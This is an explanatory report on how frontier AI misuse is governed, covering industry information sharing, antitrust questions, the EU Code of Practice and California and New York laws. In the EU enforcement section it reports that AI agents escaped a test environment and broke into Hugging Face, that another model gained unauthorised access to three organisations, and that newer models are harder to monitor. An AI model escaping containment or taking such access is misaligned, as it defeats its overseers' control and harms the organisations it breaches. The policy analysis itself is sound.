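Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined later. By March 2025, all six had signed an agreement on sharing information, after their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it should cover. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three kinds of information.

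| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, a model's ability to act on its own |

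A gang that writes scam emails through an ordinary account may not fit any of these categories, because it hasn't broken into a model and each fraud is small. The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow so that specialists would receive information they could act on. A narrow scope makes sense for biological weapons, but it leaves out much of the fraud and sexual imagery that people encounter.

The Forum describes only in outline how members share a report. Suppose Google's testers find a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The agreement is voluntary, so Google first decides whether to share the jailbreak. If it does, it sends the details through the Forum's confidential channel to specialists at other member companies, who can try the jailbreak on their own models. They may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety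 or security, such as improving filters, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. This restriction matters most for capabilities of concern, because a report on how well a rival's model can hack might otherwise help the recipient build a better product.

Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by alerting researchers at other companies to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either honest or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credited the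 exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither update gives the number of reports, how quickly they arrived or how many flaws companies fixed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how often members use the channel.

The most specific account of companies using the Frontier Model Forum to share information concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A business commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models this way. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Copying makes misuse easier, but it also costs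 the original developers money, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share a finding that embarrassed them or helped a competitor.

All six members of the Forum are American, and an attacker can use a model from a company that isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. It wants to keep these exchanges separate from the incident reports that some laws now require, because companies would share less if every warning could create a legal duty. That is probably true, but keeping them separate also means that six companies could know about a near miss that no regulator hears about.

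### Matching images and judging conduct

Online platforms have long shared information about child sexual abuse images. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which gives a picture a fingerprint that still matches after someone resizes the image. Once an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children can add the image's fingerprint to a list. Platforms then compare new uploads with the list, without having to send each other the image.

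Image fingerprints are easy to share because every platform uses them only to check whether a picture is one that analysts already know. Such a picture is illegal no matter who uploads it, and a reviewer can settle a doubtful match by looking at the picture.

Conduct is much harder to judge. Someone who asks a model to scan a server and then write code that exploits a flaw may be an attacker or a security tester hired by the server's owner. To tell the difference, a second company might need to read the person's conversations, which could contain private information or trade secrets if the person is an honest customer.

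Sharing can also spread one company's mistakes to others. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are attackers, and its software flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else. If the company shared a list of the flagged users, it would contain 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest people. If that company and five others banned everyone on the list, those 10,000 people could lose access to six services.

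Companies can treat a shared warning as a reason to investigate. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has taken this approach since 2023 with Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange clues about child abuse, such as usernames and email addresses. A company that receives a clue must check it against its own evidence and rules before acting.

Fingerprints also have a serious weakness against AI misuse because they match only known material. An image generator can produce a new abuse image that isn't on the list, and an attacker can reword a jailbreak in thousands of ways. Companies therefore need to share how an attack works as well as examples of it.

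### What others can do with a threat report

AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anyone can read them, including the police, security firms and AI companies outside the Forum. According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report described misuse of Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons-related work.

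In one case from that report, attackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys. Several groups could act on this information without knowing who the attackers were. An app's developers could search their own code and cancel any keys they found. Cloud companies could look for strange logins that used keys from mobile apps. Other AI companies could check whether any customer was submitting code from thousands of unrelated apps, although some of those customers would be security researchers.

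Attackers read these reports too, and may learn what gave them away. Companies therefore have good reason to leave out the exact prompts and detection methods, though these are often what another AI company would most like to have. The Forum's confidential channel can carry such details when they fall within its scope. Reports can also arrive late. Anthropic's report covered operations the company had disrupted as far back as December 2025, so some of the warnings may have been nine months old.

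Trent is more suspicious, and describes talk of existential risk as marketing by Anthropic. A company chooses which cases to publish, and a successful investigation makes it look vigilant, but its report can still help an app developer find an exposed key.

### When cooperation becomes a restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

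Safety does not fit easily into that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

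Companies that tell each other about a jailbreak face little antitrust risk, because each company still decides what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

A common safety standard carries more antitrust risk if companies can use it to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court later ruled that one of them was not immune from antitrust liability. Large AI developers could similarly exclude competitors by agreeing on a test that only they could afford.

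Companies take the most legal risk when they agree to delay new models or slow their improvement, because such an agreement directly limits what customers can buy. The risk remains even if they believe the models are unsafe.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that companies needn't wait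 for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class that would let them represent other subscribers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

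Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs argue the companies made their agreement "in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, but they also cite OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake or object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

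Much will depend on whether the companies made an agreement. Courts generally require more evidence of one than competitors praising the same idea, and Altman's reply was about starting safety work, which doesn't require slowing anything down. The weeks of joint work could help the plaintiffs if the companies discussed release dates, but not if they only compared security measures.

The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. If that argument succeeds, executives will learn not to ask in public whether a safety agreement is lawful, and outsiders will know less about what companies are planning.

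### An exemption or clearer guidance

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which antitrust experts answered a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that leading developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

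Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Meserole, whose organization's members need to know what information they may exchange, asked Congress in June for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

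Companies currently have little federal guidance on how antitrust law applies to this sharing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They were working on replacements in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. But the letter doesn't stop customers from suing.

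An exemption passed by Congress could stop antitrust lawsuits. Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow one in July 2026 for AI companies that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Guidance is probably enough to protect companies that exchange jailbreaks, since no customer gets a worse product, but it is much less likely to protect companies that agree to slow down. If the government thinks a delay is necessary, requiring one by law would be safer, because companies that obey the same rule have not made an agreement with each other.

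### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two of the companies in the lawsuit, announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. This cooperation is much easier to defend than the conduct challenged in the lawsuit.

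Security researchers call this kind of process coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. With ordinary software, the finder can publish the details once the maker has issued a patch. But these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so there is no single maker to notify. Every organisation that relies on an affected method has to replace it, which can take years.

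The companies therefore kept the attack secret but publicised the remedy, urging everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

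The companies named no algorithm, which gives attackers less to work with but also makes it harder for defenders to set priorities. A bank, for example, can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Official warnings added to the confusion. On 2 December, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA on its own described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

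The secret may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

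## The European Union's Code of Practice and the law behind it

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to tell the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography. In the European Union, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the authorities can fine them if they don't. The Act states this duty in one sentence, so in July 2025 the EU published a much longer, voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a company can show it has complied.

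### Short duties and a long code

The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The rules that apply to every company offering such a model in the EU have little to do with misuse. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, these companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

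Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models because of their capabilities or number of users, for example. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists four duties for these companies:

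- test the model, including by attacking it, to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act doesn't specify how hard the testers must try or how much protection is adequate. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code that would specify both, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and its chairs expected it to apply to five to 15 companies.

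### What a company does under the Code

Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that plans to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws starts with a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories do. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, gets an unredacted copy. The framework has to include the company's forecast of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. At least once a year after release, the company checks whether the framework is still adequate and records any failures to follow it.

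Next, the company identifies the systemic risks. It can add others, but the Code names four that it must always consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as using targeted deception to distort the beliefs of large populations;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

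The first three mainly concern misuse. Manipulation is included even though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared. Ordinary fraud is missing. Child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images appear only among the examples companies use to look for further risks. A company could decide that neither is a systemic risk, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can produce such images.

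For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testing rules are stricter. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could. For the hacking model, this might mean giving it the tools a criminal gang would use and testing a version with its refusals removed. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison said in their frameworks that they intended to meet this standard. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

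The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must set its own measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and justify them to the AI Office. It also needs a safety margin, since testers may have missed something or attackers may find a way around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. The chapter has no clause that lets the company relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model.

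Under the Code, safeguards have to withstand attempts to get around them, including by retraining the model. The Code suggests measures such as filters, refusal training and gradual release to vetted users, but requires none of them. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to take that plan into account when choosing safeguards.

The security rules are more exact. A company must protect its model from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This minimum doesn't include attacks by foreign states, though a company must also protect against any other attackers it expects. It must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and review who has access at least every six months. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

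A company is exempt from these security measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could legally download a better model. But each powerful open-weight release also reduces the number of models that companies must protect.

By the day it releases a model, a company should give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes all important test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge whether the company has interpreted the results fairly. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

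NIST's draft guidelines also list many of these records, but under the Code a regulator receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the company releases the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version explaining its decision. The hacking model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

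### When a company may skip outside evaluation

With two exceptions, the Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff's testing. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough time, information and access to test the model properly.

The first is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The company has to show that:

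1. it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
2. the new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
3. it knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify for an exemption from outside testing, which saves evaluators from repeating work that would add little information. However, any model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some new models could therefore avoid outside testing by being compared with an old model that never had outside testing itself. This loophole matters less for the most capable models,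 because they are now far more capable than those of mid-2025.

The second exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, so an exception like this is probably necessary. But it also gives companies a reason to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse. The company has to explain in its Model Report why it went without them, which gives the AI Office a chance to object, at least after the fact.

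After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies under the first exception. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### How much the Code adds to one duty

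Incident reporting shows how far the drafters went beyond the wording of the Act.

| | Article 55 of the Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Relevant information" about the incident and possible remedies | Nine items, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause |
| First report | "Without undue delay" | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Later reports | Not specified | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |
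| Records | Not specified | Kept for at least five years |

The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It has to report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved.

The reporting period starts when the company learns of the model's involvement. If attackers use a model to steal a hospital's records on 1 March and the developer connects its model to the theft on 20 March, the first report is due by 25 March. A developer that pays little attention might not make the connection until the summer, which would delay its deadline. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to monitor how people use their models and to check sources such as police and media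 reports. But it is much easier to prove that a company reported an attack six days after receiving an email about it than that the company should have noticed the attack months earlier.

### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the Code could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not among the signatories.

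Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does contain many details that are not in the Act, such as the two-day deadline and the random samples. But words like "adequate" in the Act needed more detail, and companies can propose a different way to comply.

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It might do this by submitting its own framework, test results and incident procedures, with an explanation of how they satisfy Article 55. xAI has to show such means for the duties covered by the chapters it rejected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that don't sign.

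Companies can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a formal standard for these duties.

### The Commission's powers and the size of a fine

Companies have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

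Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents and information, and to demand access to a model to evaluate it. It can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restrictions, withdrawals and recalls work best on models that run on a company's own servers, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

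The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for these duties as the Act does for failing to mark AI-made media:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × worldwide turnover in the previous year) and €15 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. These are maximums, and any fine must be proportionate.

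The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access to its model, or fails to comply with an order or a request for information. It can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives companies a stronger reason to be honest with the AI Office than with journalists. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

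Breaking the Code isn't on this list. A signatory that reports an incident on day seven instead of day five has broken a promise, but the Commission would still have to show that the delay was "undue" under the Act. Even so, the Commission can compare a company's conduct with the Code, and it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Later legislation has changed other parts of the Act more than the rules for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2026, gave providers of older systems extra time to mark AI-made media and delayed rules for high-risk uses. For instance, certain organisations that use high-risk systems need not assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. But the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to Article 53, on the duties of all general-purpose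 providers, or to Article 101, on fines. The Omnibus also did not postpone the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

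Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The same duties on security and risk assessment apply to malfunctions like these and to misuse. If a company can't keep a model inside a test environment, that is a reason to examine its other security measures.

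On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients, but said in October that the first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Monitoring is particularly relevant to misuse, because a developer that doesn't monitor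 its customers is unlikely to notice an attacker among them.

By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

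On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, these requests are the only use of its new powers that the Commission has publicly confirmed, and it has announced no fine, restriction or recall under the rules for general-purpose models.

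An investigation would raise a difficult legal question, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 requires companies to address risks that come from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two passages is to apply the duty to further work on a model already on the market, but not to a model that has never been released. The outcome would then depend on whether the models that escaped were already on the market.

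People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code would support this view, since signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so they would find it awkward to argue that nobody expected them to assess the risks of testing. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act, and a court might still side with the companies.

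### Did industry weaken the Code?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the drafters had given AI developers privileged access and too much influence over the rules they would have to follow. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions workshops for providers as one source of feedback, alongside a survey open to other participants. Consulting the companies was reasonable, because they knew most about how to test their own models, but they also had the most to gain from lenient rules.

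Much in the final text supports the critics. Companies define their own risk tiers, judge their own test results and can sometimes go without outside evaluators. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those declarations, for example by verifying test results and how much computing power a company has used.

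The chairs concede that they made difficult trade-offs within legal constraints, but they call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET agrees that the chapter goes far beyond what companies were doing at the time. Both claims are plausible, since the White House and Seoul commitments gave no regulator a right to see unredacted test results. Meta's complaint that the Code goes too far also makes it unlikely that industry got everything it wanted, though a company can lobby successfully and still object to what remains.

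The value of the self-declarations will depend largely on whether the AI Office has enough people to check them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. If the rules cover five to 15 companies, as the chairs assumed, that is roughly two to seven people per company. Each company may have several models, and a single evaluation can take a month. The chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole, along with higher pay and faster hiring to compete with the companies for staff.

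### The burden on smaller firms

Lawyers, security staff and evaluators are harder for a start-up to afford than for a large developer, which can spread their cost over billions of euros in sales. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. Mistral nevertheless signed the Code a few weeks later.

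Most small AI companies don't have to follow the safety and security chapter, because they build on other developers' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Smaller companies that do develop a model with systemic risk can write a less detailed Model Report, put one board member rather than a committee in charge of oversight, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

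The fixed computing threshold could weaken this reply. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. A start-up might then have to prove that its model is not dangerous even though a more capable one has been on the market for years. The chairs therefore want the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption.

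The Code lets smaller companies write shorter reports, but they still have to test whether a model could help people make a biological weapon, and withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable. Exempting them would be riskier, because such a model would be just as dangerous if a start-up with 40 employees released it.

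## California and New York: laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its most demanding duties, including writing a safety framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies are exempt from those duties, however dangerous their models are. The law also gives the large companies more discretion than the EU's Code does. Each one writes and publishes its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it.

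### What SB 53 requires

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes computing used for later changes to the model. A large frontier developer also passes the revenue test, which counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large ones.

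A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit already covered most of this. The state leaves each company to set the thresholds, choose the safeguards and decide how much risk is too much. The company must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but the law doesn't require that evaluation. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not.

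Large developers have several other duties:

- When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
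- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

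The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

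The first of these is plainly misuse, but the second leaves out much misuse. If a criminal directs a model through each stage of a break-in, a human is overseeing the attack, so it may not count, however much damage it does. Even in the largely automated attack reported in November 2025, people made the critical decisions.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3%, which for the same company would be $600 million, equal to the maximum penalty for 600 violations.

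### Protection for whistleblowers

A regulator that relies on a company's own reports needs some way to find out when they are wrong, so SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The protection applies if the employee had reasonable cause to believe this, even if they were mistaken.

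Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The rules of proof favour the employee. Suppose a company fires a safety tester who had told the attorney general about a missing safeguard. The tester must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the tester anyway. A tester who wins can recover legal fees, which matters when the opponent is one of the richest companies in the world.

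These protections don't cover an engineer outside safety work who sees the same problem, though California's general whistleblower law may help. The public also benefits little directly, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, however, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, PYMNTS reported. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's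 law, but the compromise kept several of the original provisions (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

The final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's tests for computing power and revenue, its ten subjects for a framework and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The main differences are these:

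| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
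| Urgent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

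Companies have less room to delay the start of New York's reporting period. If engineers have strong evidence of an incident on Monday morning, the report is due that Thursday morning, even if the company's lawyers don't confirm the incident until Friday of the following week. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers confirmed it. New York's deadline is shorter, but it applies to the same narrow set of incidents.

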